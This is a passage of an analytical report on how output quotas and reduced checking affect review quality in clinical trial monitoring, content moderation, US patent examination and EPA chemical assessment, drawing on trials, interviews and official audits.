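A French trial called OPTIMON made a similar comparison, with a less reassuring result for lighter monitoring. It covered 759 participants at 68 sites in 22 studies. Klatte reports that major problems remained in 40% of participants under risk-adapted monitoring and 34% under full monitoring. The estimated relative difference was 8% in favour of full monitoring, but it could have been as high as 22%, which exceeds the trial's non-inferiority margin of 11%. OPTIMON therefore did not establish that lighter monitoring was good enough, or that it was worse.

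Major eligibility problems remained in 12% of participants under the lighter approach and 6% under full monitoring. Klatte suggests this is because checking eligibility usually requires extensive comparison with medical records. Consent problems were less common with lighter monitoring (7%) than with full monitoring (10%). Under the lighter approach, staff checked consent forms remotely, using a procedure designed to catch mistakes before a patient joined the trial. This early check may have worked better than a more thorough one months later.

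Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, the summary of the review that Klatte led, combines the results of ADAMON and OPTIMON. Patients under risk-based monitoring were 1.03 times as likely to have a remaining major problem as those under extensive monitoring. The 95% interval runs from 0.81 to 1.33, so the true effect could be anything from about a fifth fewer patients with problems to a third more. Cochrane rates the certainty of this evidence as moderate. Extensive monitoring cost up to 3.4 times as much as risk-based monitoring.

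That cost comparison leaves out extra work at the trial's head office, which can be considerable. In a study of six French-run trials, also in the review, verifying only key data cut monitors' time from 317 hours to 140. But it led to 587 more queries about the data, which took an estimated 294 hours to resolve, and the total cost rose by about €3,100. Some of the increase may have been because staff were new to the method.

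Another study in the review randomly assigned 196 sites in an international HIV trial, START, to have annual visits or none. All sites also had central data checks and checks by their own staff. Major problems were found in 6.4% of participants at the visited sites and 3.8% at the others. This need not contradict ADAMON, because START counted the problems that checks found, while ADAMON counted the problems that were left. More visits can easily increase the number found without reducing the number left.

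The visits in START cost about $2 million, or roughly $37,000 for each additional participant found to have a problem. According to Cochrane, none of the problems that went unnoticed without visits had a serious impact on patients' safety or the trial's results.

### Choosing which sites to visit

Sponsors can save more effort if they can use centrally collected data to decide which sites need a visit. Stenning and colleagues tested this in TEMPER, a matched study that was not randomised. Staff picked 42 sites to visit using warning signs, or triggers, such as late forms, slow answers to queries and unusual numbers of serious adverse events. They matched each visit with one to a site that had raised little or no concern, was of similar size and had been in the trial for a similar time.

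Monitors found a new major or critical problem on 88% of the triggered visits and 81% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many of the problems involved re-consent, where patients sign a new form after the trial's information changes, often because of minor updates about side effects. Without the re-consent problems, the figures were 86% and 60%, a much clearer difference. A committee that didn't know which visits were triggered had recommended this second analysis before anyone saw the results, so it deserves some weight.

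Stenning and colleagues concluded that the triggers did not distinguish well enough between good and bad sites. Even excluding problems with re-consent, monitors found major problems at most of the sites that had looked fine in the data. A sponsor that visited only the suspicious sites would have missed these. However, none of the problems threatened the trials' results, and Klatte cites a later analysis suggesting that 98% of them could theoretically have been detected or prevented centrally.

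Statistical checks did better in a small study of one large international trial. Monitors found major problems at 11 of the 12 sites that the statistics had flagged, but at only two of nine comparison sites, which local teams had picked as potentially problematic. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial plans, cites central statistical monitoring as an example of a method with relatively strong evidence.

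Risk-based monitoring also shifts effort within each site towards the most important data. *Impact of monitoring approaches on data quality in clinical trials* (2023) compared the errors remaining in four large trials, using about 1.7 million data points under traditional monitoring and 320,000 under risk-based monitoring.

| Type of data | Errors left per 10,000 data points, traditional | Errors left per 10,000 data points, risk-based |
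| --- | --- | --- |
| All data | 37 | 40 |
| Most important data on whether the treatment works | 28 | 15 |
| Most important data on safety | 67 | 49 |

Errors were slightly more common overall under risk-based monitoring, but much rarer in the data that mattered most for judging the treatment. The difference for safety data could be due to chance. Nobody assigned the monitoring method at random, so other differences between the trials may explain some of these results. Still, the results fit what one would expect if monitors gave up checks on minor data to concentrate on important data.

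### Why fewer checks can lose so little

ADAMON and START support, in a narrow sense, the intuition that more checking catches more problems. But later checks may add little if the first ones cover the riskiest data or if the same mistake recurs. Suppose a site has 20 patients, and a monitor verifies the records of four chosen at random and recognises any error in them.

| Patients affected by the same error | Chance that the monitor sees it at least once |
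| --- | --- |
| 20 | 100% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 4 | 62% |
| 1 | 20% |

Checking a small sample of patients' records is a very good way to find a mistake that staff make with most patients, and the sponsor can then have the site look for it in the remaining records. But checking a sample will miss most one-off errors. This is often acceptable, because one mistyped blood pressure will hardly change the average result of a large trial. It is less acceptable to miss an unreported liver failure, because a single case may matter a great deal. This may be why ADAMON's clearest sign of harm was in unreported adverse events.

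### Checking less is not the same as checking faster

These studies varied how much monitors checked and where. None of them tested what happens when an employer rewards monitors for speed.

Monitors in ADAMON don't seem to have hurried. They fully checked about 97% of the audited patients at sites with extensive monitoring and 35% at sites with risk-adapted monitoring. Extensive monitoring took 2.7 times as many hours and covered about 2.7 times as large a share of patients, which suggests that monitors in both groups spent roughly as long on each patient they fully checked. They also found problems in almost the same share of those patients, 62% under extensive monitoring and 64% under risk-adapted monitoring.

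A quota usually reduces the time for each case without specifying which checks to drop. The patent examiners still had to decide every application after a promotion, but with less time for each. A reviewer in that position has to choose what to skip, and may skip whatever takes longest. ADAMON's monitors had a written plan, based on a risk assessment, that specified what to leave out. The results therefore support deliberately cutting low-value checks, as an AI lab might do by giving routine launches a lighter review than risky ones. They don't show that reviewers can safely do the same checks in half the time.

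### What monitors fear and what regulators expect

At the University Hospital Basel, which used the ADAMON approach, all three monitors who gave interviews feared that fewer visits would cause them to miss systematic errors. One pointed out that if a site replaced the doctor who recruits patients, a monitor who visits once a year might not learn for many months that the new doctor was giving patients the wrong information. Two wanted to check all the data for a few patients instead of a few items for many patients. All three thought more frequent visits would improve the data, but said tight budgets often prevented such visits.

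ADAMON partly answers these concerns. Its plan for medium-risk trials included one complete check per site, much as the two monitors wanted. One monitor also believed that staff take more care when they expect regular visits, but ADAMON found no improvement among later patients, which gives that idea little support. The worry about timing is harder to dismiss, because even a sample that is certain to reveal an existing systematic error will miss one that starts after the monitor's only visit.

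Regulators have nevertheless moved towards risk-based monitoring. American and European agencies began promoting it in 2013, and the international guideline for clinical trials adopted it in 2016, according to *Monitoring in practice*, a survey of British academic trials. The current version of that guideline, ICH E6(R3), took effect in the European Union in July 2025.

Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), sponsors should base the amount and type of monitoring on the risks they have identified, and adjust it as they learn more. They may verify a sample of the data, but may need a larger one if earlier checks find problems. Central monitoring can reduce or sometimes replace site visits. It should include checks for missing data, outliers and figures that vary too little, which can be a sign of fabrication.

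The guideline also keeps monitoring separate from auditing. Monitors must not be involved in the trial's clinical work at the site they check, and the sponsor's auditors should be independent of the trial. A sponsor that cuts back on monitoring visits can therefore use auditors to find out what its monitors are missing.

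## What content moderators and auditors report about working to a target

Unlike ADAMON's monitors, content moderators with a quota mostly have to decide for themselves which checks to skip. Dozens of them have described how they do it, in interviews with journalists, academics, a research agency and a trade union.

### Seconds per item

For *To let content be or not be* (2025), Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 moderators in India. According to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), these moderators routinely had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, or 15 to 20 seconds for each.

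*Behind TikTok's boom* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2022) draws on interviews with nine people in Colombia who moderated TikTok videos for a contractor, Teleperformance. One of them, Álvaro (not his real name), had to get through 900 videos a day and said he had about 15 seconds for each. *Cleaning Up in the Attention Economy* (Revealing Reality, 2022) draws on interviews with five moderators at an unnamed video platform. Their target was 1,300 to 1,700 videos a day, and several said it had been closer to 1,000 when they started.

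For *The Trauma Floor*, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a contractor that moderated Facebook and Instagram posts in Phoenix, Arizona. A moderator he calls Miguel handled up to 400 items a day and spent less than 30 seconds on each. Miguel had no formal quota, but managers asked for an explanation if his daily count fell into the 200s.

| Workplace | Items per day | Working time per item | Time per item, as reported |
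| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India, several platforms (2025) | about 1,500 | 19 seconds | 15–20 seconds |
| Unnamed video platform (2022) | 1,300–1,700 | 14–18 seconds | – |
| TikTok, Colombia (2022) | 900 | 28 seconds | about 15 seconds |
| Facebook, Phoenix (2019) | up to 400 | 62 seconds | under 30 seconds |

The third column is the length of the shift, minus breaks, divided by the number of items. The calculation assumes an eight-hour shift for Phoenix and deducts no breaks for India.

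In India, the time workers report spending on each post matches their workload, but in Colombia and Phoenix it is only about half of what the workload allows. At 15 seconds each, 900 videos would take Álvaro less than four of his seven working hours. He may spend the rest choosing which rule a video breaks, waiting for the next video, or watching a few long ones. Miguel also lost time whenever he had to ask a colleague about a rule. A company that calculated handle time from its quota could therefore believe that moderators look at each post for about twice as long as they do.

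The size of a target is a poor guide to which moderators are most rushed, because a video takes longer to judge than a line of text. One of the Colombian moderators, who reviewed videos of up to a minute, had a target of only 200 to 250 per shift.

Moderators who miss targets can lose substantial pay. Álvaro could add a quarter to his basic salary by meeting his targets for output, timekeeping and accuracy, but he usually earned close to the basic amount. He once watched only 700 videos in a shift and received a disciplinary notice for "work avoidance", which made him ineligible for that month's bonus. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* surveyed 206 moderators and interviewed more than 40 in six countries. Many interviewees said that productivity bonuses made up as much as half of their pay. Some worked beyond their scheduled hours to keep up, and patent examiners told GAO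 they did the same.

### How moderators save time

Moderators can save time by choosing whichever decision takes the fewest clicks. In *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (2025), Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas describe a moderator who shared her screen with them while she worked. She needed two steps to remove a post and four to make it less visible. To keep up her pace, she skipped posts already marked for reduced visibility when they reached her, so impersonations and similar posts often stayed up until another moderator dealt with them.

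The University of Queensland reports that on some platforms, moderators faced with the same choice tended to remove the post altogether. The two extra steps could therefore lead to a miss or an excessive penalty, perhaps depending on whether the moderator could leave the post for someone else. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest standardising the number of steps for each kind of decision, a fix that doesn't require a lower quota.

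Moderators in the Indian study also preferred items they could judge quickly and put off complex ones. Over time, they reduced long guidelines to a short list of clear violations they could remember. As in the search model, this should lower recall for problems that depend on context but not for obvious ones.

Another moderator removed every word her software had highlighted, without checking how the user meant it. This causes false alarms when the word is part of a harmless joke, and presumably misses abuse that contains no highlighted word. But her supervisor had told her to make sure no highlighted word remained, so the employer was at least partly responsible for the shortcut.

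The moderators who spoke to Revealing Reality sped videos up, played several at once and watched some without sound. Nicolas played up to four at a time at four times normal speed, and estimated that he got through 30 to 40 hours of video a day. That estimate is high but believable, because it would mean an average length of one to two minutes across 1,300 to 1,700 videos.

Some of this is sensible, as when Caroline sped up cooking videos because they were unlikely to contain swearing. But Christian passed a video in Russian at four times normal speed, and his manager suggested that he watch it again at normal speed. Muting a video may be riskier than it seems. As these moderators understood the system, software filtered the videos first, and then other moderators looked at still images from them, so Nicolas and his colleagues were the first people who could hear the sound. One of them said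 that the company hired moderators partly for their languages. If they muted a video, it went on circulating without anyone having listened to it.

These accounts can't show how common each shortcut is. Revealing Reality approached well over 100 people to find five who would talk, and many moderators have signed agreements not to discuss their work. Unhappy workers may be keener to give interviews, but those who take the most shortcuts may prefer to keep quiet, so the interviews could overstate or understate how common shortcuts are. An anonymous survey of everyone at one site would be better. Accounting researchers have long used such surveys to ask financial auditors, who work to time budgets, whether they sign off checks they haven't done. Even a good survey would measure how many people admit to a shortcut, not how many problems get through because of it.

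Moderators' accounts of how they save time are fairly persuasive. People with different employers in different countries describe the same methods, and some admit their own mistakes. Some moderators told UNI Global Union that they watched videos at double or triple speed, and others at one site said they had to follow two streams at once. In India, the researchers saw some of the shortcuts themselves, so that evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

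It is harder to tell how many misses the targets cause, because nobody compared the same moderators under a higher and a lower target. Moderators also make mistakes that a lower quota would not prevent. Six of Newton's interviewees had made wrong decisions because an outdated instruction appeared at the top of their internal news feed. In Colombia, a moderator with a phobia covered her screen for ten seconds whenever she got a video of people eating live animals.

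### Scoring accuracy by agreement

Employers can try to limit the damage from haste by scoring quality as well as speed. Facebook told its contractors to put accuracy above everything else and set a 95% target. The Phoenix site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s, and a moderator who fell below 95% could lose their job.

Each week, Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of Miguel's 1,500 or so decisions. A quality auditor at Cognizant reviewed them, and Facebook's own staff then reviewed some of the auditor's decisions. Miguel's accuracy was essentially the share of his decisions that the auditors agreed with. He had to match the auditor's reason for removing a post as well as the decision itself. He told Newton that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, his decision counted as correct.

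A moderator can even score lower by finding more harmful posts. Suppose 150 of 1,000 posts are harmful, the auditor finds 60% of them, and nobody flags a harmless post. A moderator who finds all 150 will disagree with the auditor about 60 posts, score 94% and miss the target, while one who overlooks the same 60 posts as the auditor will score 100%.

Moderators therefore do best by guessing what the auditor would say. If the auditor is also in a hurry and finds mostly easy problems, looking for deep ones gains moderators little and may even count against them. They can appeal, and a good appeal might persuade the auditor that the problem is real, but appealing takes time too. At Phoenix, a more senior colleague also had to approve the appeal first.

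Two former auditors told Newton that moderators regularly lobbied them to change decisions, although the rules prohibited it. One of them, Randy, said that moderators had tried to intimidate him in the car park five or six times in a year, and he started bringing a gun to work. An auditor who gives in raises the accuracy score without improving anyone's decisions.

Chance also strongly affects a weekly score based on so few decisions. If an auditor agrees with 97% of a moderator's decisions in the long run and checks 55 of them a week, the moderator will still score below 95% in nearly a quarter of weeks. That gives even good moderators a reason to dispute every error. In *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020), a New York University report, Barrett lists such disputes among the problems of outsourced moderation because they take up time and attention.

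The platform in Revealing Reality's study checked far more decisions, about a tenth of the total. It still counted a "bad case" whenever a moderator tagged or flagged a video differently from a co-worker, and one moderator said that too many bad cases reduced the bonus. Checking more decisions makes the score less random, but comparing two people's decisions can't reveal problems that both missed.

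Measuring agreement makes sense if the aim is consistency, because reasonable people disagree about many posts and a platform needs thousands of moderators to apply its rules in the same way. Even then, the scores may do little to make decisions consistent. The Indian moderators had to be at least 95% accurate, yet Chatterjee and colleagues concluded that their decisions were "plausibility driven rather than consistency driven". If auditors reviewed posts without seeing the first decision, they couldn't simply endorse it, but two hurried people could still each miss the same thing.

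### What the error figures cover

In November 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that moderators made the wrong decision in more than 10% of cases. Barrett applied a 10% error rate to the three million or more items that users and software reported on Facebook each day, and arrived at 300,000 mistakes a day.

The number of items fits Miguel's account. If 15,000 moderators shared three million items a day and each worked five days a week, each would review 280 per working day, and Miguel averaged about 300. The error rate is less useful, because Zuckerberg didn't separate misses from false alarms. It is also close to the rate at which auditors disagreed with moderators in Phoenix. If it came from audits like those, it leaves out everything that both the moderator and the auditor missed.

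More recent figures come from the European Union's Digital Services Act, which lets users challenge a platform's decision, first with the platform and then with an independent body. Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users appealed internally in the first two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* puts the rate at 39% for the second half of 2025, based on reports from very large platforms, including shopping sites. TikTok reversed 46% of the decisions users appealed, and YouTube reversed 10%.

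These appeals mostly concern posts and accounts that a platform had restricted, so they reveal false alarms better than misses. They are also weak evidence about hurried reviewers, because software makes many of the decisions. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found that TikTok made 91% of its reported moderation decisions entirely automatically during the same six months. A low reversal rate might mean that a platform makes few mistakes, or that it is reluctant to admit them.

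Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) comes closer to measuring the violations that platforms miss. The centre, an independent body, reviewed more than 2,100 posts between April 2025 and March 2026 that platforms had left up despite a complaint. It disagreed with the platform's decision on 63% of them, compared with 52% of nearly 600 posts that platforms had removed. Among posts left up after users reported them as hate speech, it disagreed with 70% of the decisions.

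The 63% figure covers only decisions that somebody contested, so it is not the share of all such decisions that are wrong. If only 1% were wrong, users would have to be about 170 times as likely to contest a wrong decision as a right one to produce that figure. If 10% were wrong, they would have to be 15 times as likely. One can't calculate the overall error rate without knowing how users choose what to contest.

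Maynard also reports that platforms lost 85.5% of the cases that independent bodies decided in late 2025. The bodies may have decided many of those cases without judging the content. Appeals Centre Europe ruled for the user in 72% of all its cases because the platform hadn't sent it the content.

Platforms must publish recall for their automated systems. Facebook reported accuracy that rounds to 100% but recall of 52%. YouTube reported 99% accuracy and 0.15% recall for its software, excluding advertisements. Trujillo and colleagues found problems in every platform's reporting, so YouTube's recall figure may partly reflect how the company calculated it. None of these numbers covers human moderators, whose recall might be much higher or lower.

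Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, estimates how much harmful material users still see by having reviewers label a sample of content. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimate for adult nudity on Instagram rises from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. The company attributes the apparent rise to better training and procedures for its reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples. A company's estimate of what its moderators miss can therefore change by about half depending on how well a different group of reviewers labels the samples. The same report says that less than 0.1% of content was removed incorrectly, but that figure doesn't include harmful content that Meta missed.

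### What the companies say

After hearing what Newton's interviewees had said, Facebook invited him to visit the Phoenix site. A spokeswoman told him that the interviewees' stories didn't reflect the daily experience of most of Facebook's contractors. The site's manager was in the room when Newton met five workers who had volunteered to speak. The workers said they felt safe and supported, and one said that most of what they reviewed was mild. Cognizant promised to investigate the safety and management problems that moderators had raised.

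TikTok and Teleperformance didn't answer the detailed allegations about Colombia, but told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that they were committed to their workers' wellbeing. When the Bureau (2025) reported on moderation again, Teleperformance and another contractor, PartnerHero, gave similar assurances. A third, Telus, said it offered unlimited wellness breaks.

These replies are about the workers' welfare and don't address whether the targets make moderators miss harmful posts. Even as welfare measures, breaks are of limited use if the target stays the same. Moderators told Revealing Reality that they couldn't manage the workload if they took the breaks the company encouraged. Some of UNI Global Union's interviewees had software to blur disturbing images but didn't use it because it slowed them down. The union campaigns against unrealistic quotas, so it has a stake in such accounts.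 Still, they are what one would expect when a large part of someone's pay depends on output.

The work has also changed since some of these interviews. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the European Union in its latest report, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Social Media Today (2026). Software alone carried out 94% of the company's removals there in the first half of 2026. If software takes over the easy decisions, the ones left for people will be harder on average. Suppose four in five items take a moderator 10 seconds and the fifth takes a minute. The average is 20 seconds, so the moderator can review 1,440 items in eight hours, slightly short of a target of 1,500. If software then handles all the easy items, the average rises to a minute, and the same moderator can properly review only 480. A quota could therefore become much more harmful even if the company never raises it.

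Platforms could use their own records to find out how their targets affect what moderators miss. The platform in Revealing Reality's study raised its daily target from around 1,000 videos to as many as 1,700 while checking about a tenth of its moderators' decisions. It could randomly sample videos that moderators passed before and after the change, and have people with no quota watch them at normal speed.

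## What official audits found where quality was scored beside output

Employers that set speed targets often score quality too, as Facebook did with its 95% accuracy target for moderators. Outsiders rarely see how these scores work, but official auditors can ask for the records. In its April 2025 audit of the US patent office, GAO found that an examiner could make a clear mistake in every piece of work a supervisor checked and still get a passing score for quality.

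### A score that was hard to fail

Supervisors had to check at least eight of each examiner's office actions a year. (Office actions are the reports and decisions that an examiner sends to applicants.) For examiners at GS-12 and above, the office then calculated an error rate:

error rate = checked actions with a clear error / all actions the examiner completed that year

An examiner passed if their error rate was no higher than 6.49%. The average examiner completed about 140 actions a year, of which eight were checked, so an average examiner with clear errors in all eight would still pass, with a rate of 8 / 140 = 5.7%.

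Dividing by 140 counts the 132 unchecked actions as free of errors, while dividing by the eight the supervisor checked would give an error rate of 100%. An examiner with 140 actions could fail only if a supervisor charged errors in at least ten of them. About half of the senior examiners who sign off their own work got exactly eight checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and fewer than a fifth of all examiners got ten or more.

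The formula also rewards speed, because finishing more actions lowers the error rate. The last two rows of this table apply the formula to examiners who are faster or slower than average.

| Checked actions with a clear error | Actions completed in the year | Error rate | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 140 | 5.71% | Pass |
| 9 | 140 | 6.43% | Pass |
| 10 | 140 | 7.14% | Fail |
| 10 | 155 | 6.45% | Pass |
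| 8 | 123 | 6.50% | Fail |

An examiner with ten errors could therefore turn a fail into a pass by working 11% faster, if the supervisor found no more errors.

Other rules also made the scoring more lenient. Five errors in one action counted as one error. Supervisors could also leave an error out of the score and coach the examiner instead, and officials who had done these reviews said they usually counted an error only if the examiner kept repeating it. One official said that counting every mistake against examiners can discourage them more than it helps them. This is a sensible way to train examiners, but it makes the score a poor record of how often they make errors.

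Supervisors also did not have to pick the actions at random. One examiner told GAO their supervisor let examiners choose which actions to submit, so the examiner made sure to do those well. A single account can't show how common this is, and officials said some parts of the office do expect random selection.

In fiscal year 2023, about 84% of examiners earned a quality rating of "commendable" or "outstanding". Government guidance describes outstanding performance as rare. The office had made both ratings easier to earn the year before by relaxing their error limits.

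In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer can safely reward speed if it also measures care. The examiners' quality rating measured care too coarsely for that. An examiner who already had a top rating could not raise it by searching for another hour, but could use that hour to earn an output bonus.

### What the random checks found

A separate quality unit checks about 12,000 randomly chosen actions a year, 1% of the total, and the patent office reports the results to Congress and the public. In its reply to the audit, which GAO published, the office gave these results for the four legal requirements. The last row comes from the office's counts of actions with at least one fault.

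| Requirement | Met in fiscal 2020 | Met in fiscal 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The law allows patents on this kind of thing | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| The invention is new | 94.3% | 96.0% |
| The invention is not obvious | 88.9% | 92.2% |
| The application describes it clearly | 90.7% | 94.4% |
| All four | 77.5% | 83.5% |

About one in six actions failed at least one of the four requirements, although the scores for the individual requirements were between 92% and 98%. The office had a goal for each requirement but not for meeting all four, and its annual performance report left out the combined rate. The lowest score was for obviousness, which takes examiners the longest to check.

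These results also cast doubt on the supervisors' scores. The quality unit found faults in 16.5% of actions, more than twice the 6.49% that an individual examiner was allowed. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the quality unit counted any failure to meet a requirement, while the examiner's limit covered only "clear errors". But the gap is consistent with GAO's conclusion that the supervisors' reviews probably overstate how well examiners follow the standards.

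The unit checked nearly the same number of actions in both years, so the rate of faulty actions fell as well as the number. Appraisals have given quality equal weight since fiscal 2021, which may have helped despite the score's flaws. But GAO found that the office had never evaluated that change, and nobody can separate its effect from that of the extra time.

GAO also found that managers reopened completed checks and changed the outcome of 41 between October 2020 and May 2024, 39 of them from a failure to a pass. No reason was recorded for 30 of the 41 changes. The office ties the resulting figures to managers' bonuses, which could give managers an incentive to turn failures into passes. However, the unit must have done roughly 44,000 checks in that time, so the changes raised the compliance rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

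The bigger problem is the checks that managers didn't reopen. More than 80% of checks find no fault, and these almost never get a second look. Once the unit has shared a result with the examiner's department, its policy lets it withdraw an objection but not add one. The department has little reason to point out a fault the unit overlooked, because that would lower the department's own score. Rechecking therefore removes the checkers' false alarms but not their misses.

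Competitors expose some misses by challenging patents. The patent office's tribunal cancelled some or all of the claims in about a third of the patents whose challenges ended in fiscal 2023. Challengers pick fewer than 1% of patents, and not at random, so this is weak evidence about the average patent. When the office studied these cases, it found that the examiner had usually never seen the earlier documents that the challenger relied on. A quality checker would have to do a new search to notice such a miss. The office attributed the misses to unfamiliar technology and terminology, so more time might not have been enough without more expertise.

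### What examiners think counts

GAO held six focus groups with nearly 50 randomly selected examiners. In all six, examiners said they try to meet the quality standards in the time they have, but in most, they said they often don't finish a thorough search. Examiners can earn bonuses for output and timeliness but not for quality. One said that an examiner can survive a poor mark for quality, but "if you don't meet [output] you are gone from the job". Supervisors can grant extra time for a difficult application, but one examiner called asking for it "a cardinal sin" and another hadn't known it was possible.

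Examiners took part voluntarily and a union representative sat in, so the discussions may have overrepresented complaints. Random selection still makes the discussions better evidence than interviews with whoever will talk to a journalist. The office's own staff surveys also contain similar comments.

The patent office replied that more than 500 examiners had faced formal action over poor quality since fiscal year 2021, and that more than 400 of them had left. That is roughly 1% of examiners a year, which suggests that some do lose their jobs over quality. The number is surprising because it was hard to fail on error rate. Many of the 400 may have been junior examiners, who have every action reviewed by a senior colleague, or examiners whose supervisors checked far more than eight actions.

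The office's argument that examiners have enough time is weaker. The office pointed out that more than 45% of examiners beat their output goal by over 3% in fiscal 2023, while fewer than 6% fell below 88% of it. This shows that examiners can meet the quota, but not that they can also search thoroughly in their paid hours.

The office explained its lack of an overall quality goal by saying that it had published a single quality score from 2011 to 2015, and that applicants found the score obscured the causes of poor quality. That is a good reason to publish the four separate rates, but the office could also set a goal for the combined rate. It agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, including setting an overall goal and taking a second look at checks that had found no fault.

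### A higher quota and more checks

In October 2025, the USPTO presented a new appraisal plan that raised output requirements and increased quality checks. The pass mark for output rose from 95% to 100% of the quota, so an examiner who had been barely passing had to do about 5% more work. For GS-15 examiners, the grade factor also rose from 1.35 to 1.45, and the two changes together meant they had to do about 13% more to pass. Supervisors had to do at least four in-depth checks per examiner each quarter, up from two.

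| Part of the appraisal | Weight in fiscal 2025 | Weight in fiscal 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output | 30% | 40% |
| Quality | 30% | 40% |
| Meeting deadlines for each step | 30% | 10% |
| Professional conduct | 10% | 10% |

The weights on output and quality rose by the same amount, but deadlines also measure speed. The combined weight of output and deadlines fell from 60% to 50%, while the weight on quality rose from 30% to 40%. On paper, the plan favours quality more than the old one did. How much that matters depends on whether quality ratings start to differ between careful and careless examiners.

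Doubling the checks from eight to sixteen should help with that. If checks are random, an examiner who makes a clear error in one action in five has a 17% chance of having no errors caught in eight checks, and a 3% chance in sixteen. But if the office kept its old formula and limit, an examiner with 140 actions could have clear errors in nine of the sixteen checked and still pass.

Supervisors also began a quicker check of every first report from senior examiners before the office sends it. They look at the main claims and any others the examiner is ready to allow, so the check concentrates on the claims where a miss would do harm. But it doesn't cover later rounds, when examiners get the least credit for their time. It also takes a lot of supervisors' time. At the office-wide average of about 59 new applications per examiner a year, a supervisor with ten senior examiners would have to check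 more than 11 first reports a week, on top of the in-depth reviews.

The plan also changed the credit for reading the list of earlier documents an applicant supplies. Examiners now get an extra hour if the list has 50 or more. During GAO's audit, the office was testing how examiners use these lists. About 41% of the lists with more than 100 documents took three to four hours to read, and 29% took less than one. In a later test, examiners read the list only after deciding on the application, and about 93% of them didn't change their first report. The results are preliminary and come from a unit of only 36 examiners, but they suggest that spending less time on long lists may be fairly safe. The office could look for other safe ways to save time before it raises the quota again.

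### A smaller backlog and more departures

GAO reviewed the patent office again a year into the new plan. *Patent Backlog Reduction Efforts Pose Risks to Examiner Retention and Examination Quality*, from November 2026, reports that the backlog fell from about 838,000 applications in January 2025 to about 756,000 in August 2026. Over the same period, the average wait for a final decision rose by 11%.

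Both can happen together because the backlog counts only applications that are waiting for a first decision. An office can shrink it by issuing more first reports, even if applicants wait longer for the rest of the process. If those first reports are hurried, they may create extra rounds of work, as the rushed rejections before quota deadlines did. Another, more innocent explanation is that examiners now have to take up their oldest case every two weeks, and finishing old cases raises the average wait among finished ones. Comparing applications that examiners first took up before and after the change, and counting the rounds each one needed, would help to separate the two explanations.

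Examiners are also leaving faster. The attrition rate rose from 2.9% in fiscal 2020 to 7.6% in fiscal 2025, and was still 7.6% in the 12 months to August 2026. In a workforce of about 9,000, that means losing about 680 people a year instead of 260. Because the quota gives new examiners more hours per application, the office needs nearly two recruits to replace the output of one experienced examiner.

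The office wants to get the backlog below 599,000. At the average pace since January 2025, that would take about three more years, but GAO thinks the office is unlikely to get there before 2031 unless fewer examiners leave. Attrition had already risen before the fiscal 2026 plan took effect, so the higher quota can't have started the rise, though it may be prolonging it.

GAO based its warning about quality on interviews with examiners, their union and former officials, who said that heavier workloads and less training could make examination worse. The union has an interest in lighter quotas, and GAO didn't measure whether examiners had begun to miss more. USPTO's claim that quality improved as the backlog shrank likewise depends on how reliable its quality checks were.

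### Chemical assessors and a 90-day deadline

At the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), reporting a hazard made reviewers late, which was a bigger problem than running out of time to find hazards.

The EPA has 90 days to decide whether a new chemical poses an unreasonable risk. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* (2024), staff said they used to assess only about a fifth of new chemicals in full. In 2016 Congress required a full assessment of every one by the same deadline, but their division got no extra staff. Managers consistently testified that 90 days wasn't enough. Late cases joined a backlog, which the agency's leaders pressed the division to clear. One witness said the leaders were "pushing us like animals in a farm". Chemical companies were pressing too, and E&E News' *Watchdog slams EPA for retaliation on chemical reviews*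 reports that industry groups complained the backlog was holding up technologies such as electric vehicles and semiconductors.

The EPA tells the company its provisional conclusions before making a final decision. The company can dispute them and send more information, which staff have to consider whenever it arrives. An average case goes through two or three such rounds. Investigators heard that cases took longer when the company disagreed, and that finding fewer hazards led to quicker completion. The search model leaves out this delay because it assumes that a reviewer who finds a problem can simply record it and move on. Under the EPA's deadline, an assessor could have plenty of time to search and still have a reason not to report what they found.

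In one case, an assessor concluded that a new chemical could harm reproduction. The assessor set aside a study of a similar chemical because the researchers had given it to animals in peanut oil, which might have masked the effect. In January 2020 a senior manager called the draft "disappointing" and asked why the assessor hadn't used that study. The company also objected to the finding. The final version, in February 2021, relied on the peanut-oil study. By then, the EPA had told the company it would drop the warning about reproduction. The inspector general was investigating retaliation and didn't decide who was right about the chemical.

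*EPA Scientists Said They Were Pressured to Downplay Harms From Chemicals* (Lerner, 2024) reports the assessors' much more serious allegations that managers encouraged them to delete evidence of cancer, miscarriage and other harms from assessments, and sometimes deleted it themselves.

The inspector general's findings are narrower and concern how managers treated the assessors. The inspector general upheld some retaliation claims made by three assessors. One of them had complained of seven acts, and the inspector general upheld the complaints about two, a lower mark in the 2020 appraisal and a transfer to another division, but not the other five.

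The manager who gave the lower mark denied punishing dissent and said the appraisal reflected overall performance, including the ability to meet deadlines. The inspector general considered this reply but maintained the finding of retaliation. Even when managers act in good faith, though, assessors who stand by their findings will get worse appraisals if disputes over hazards delay cases and appraisals reward finishing on time.

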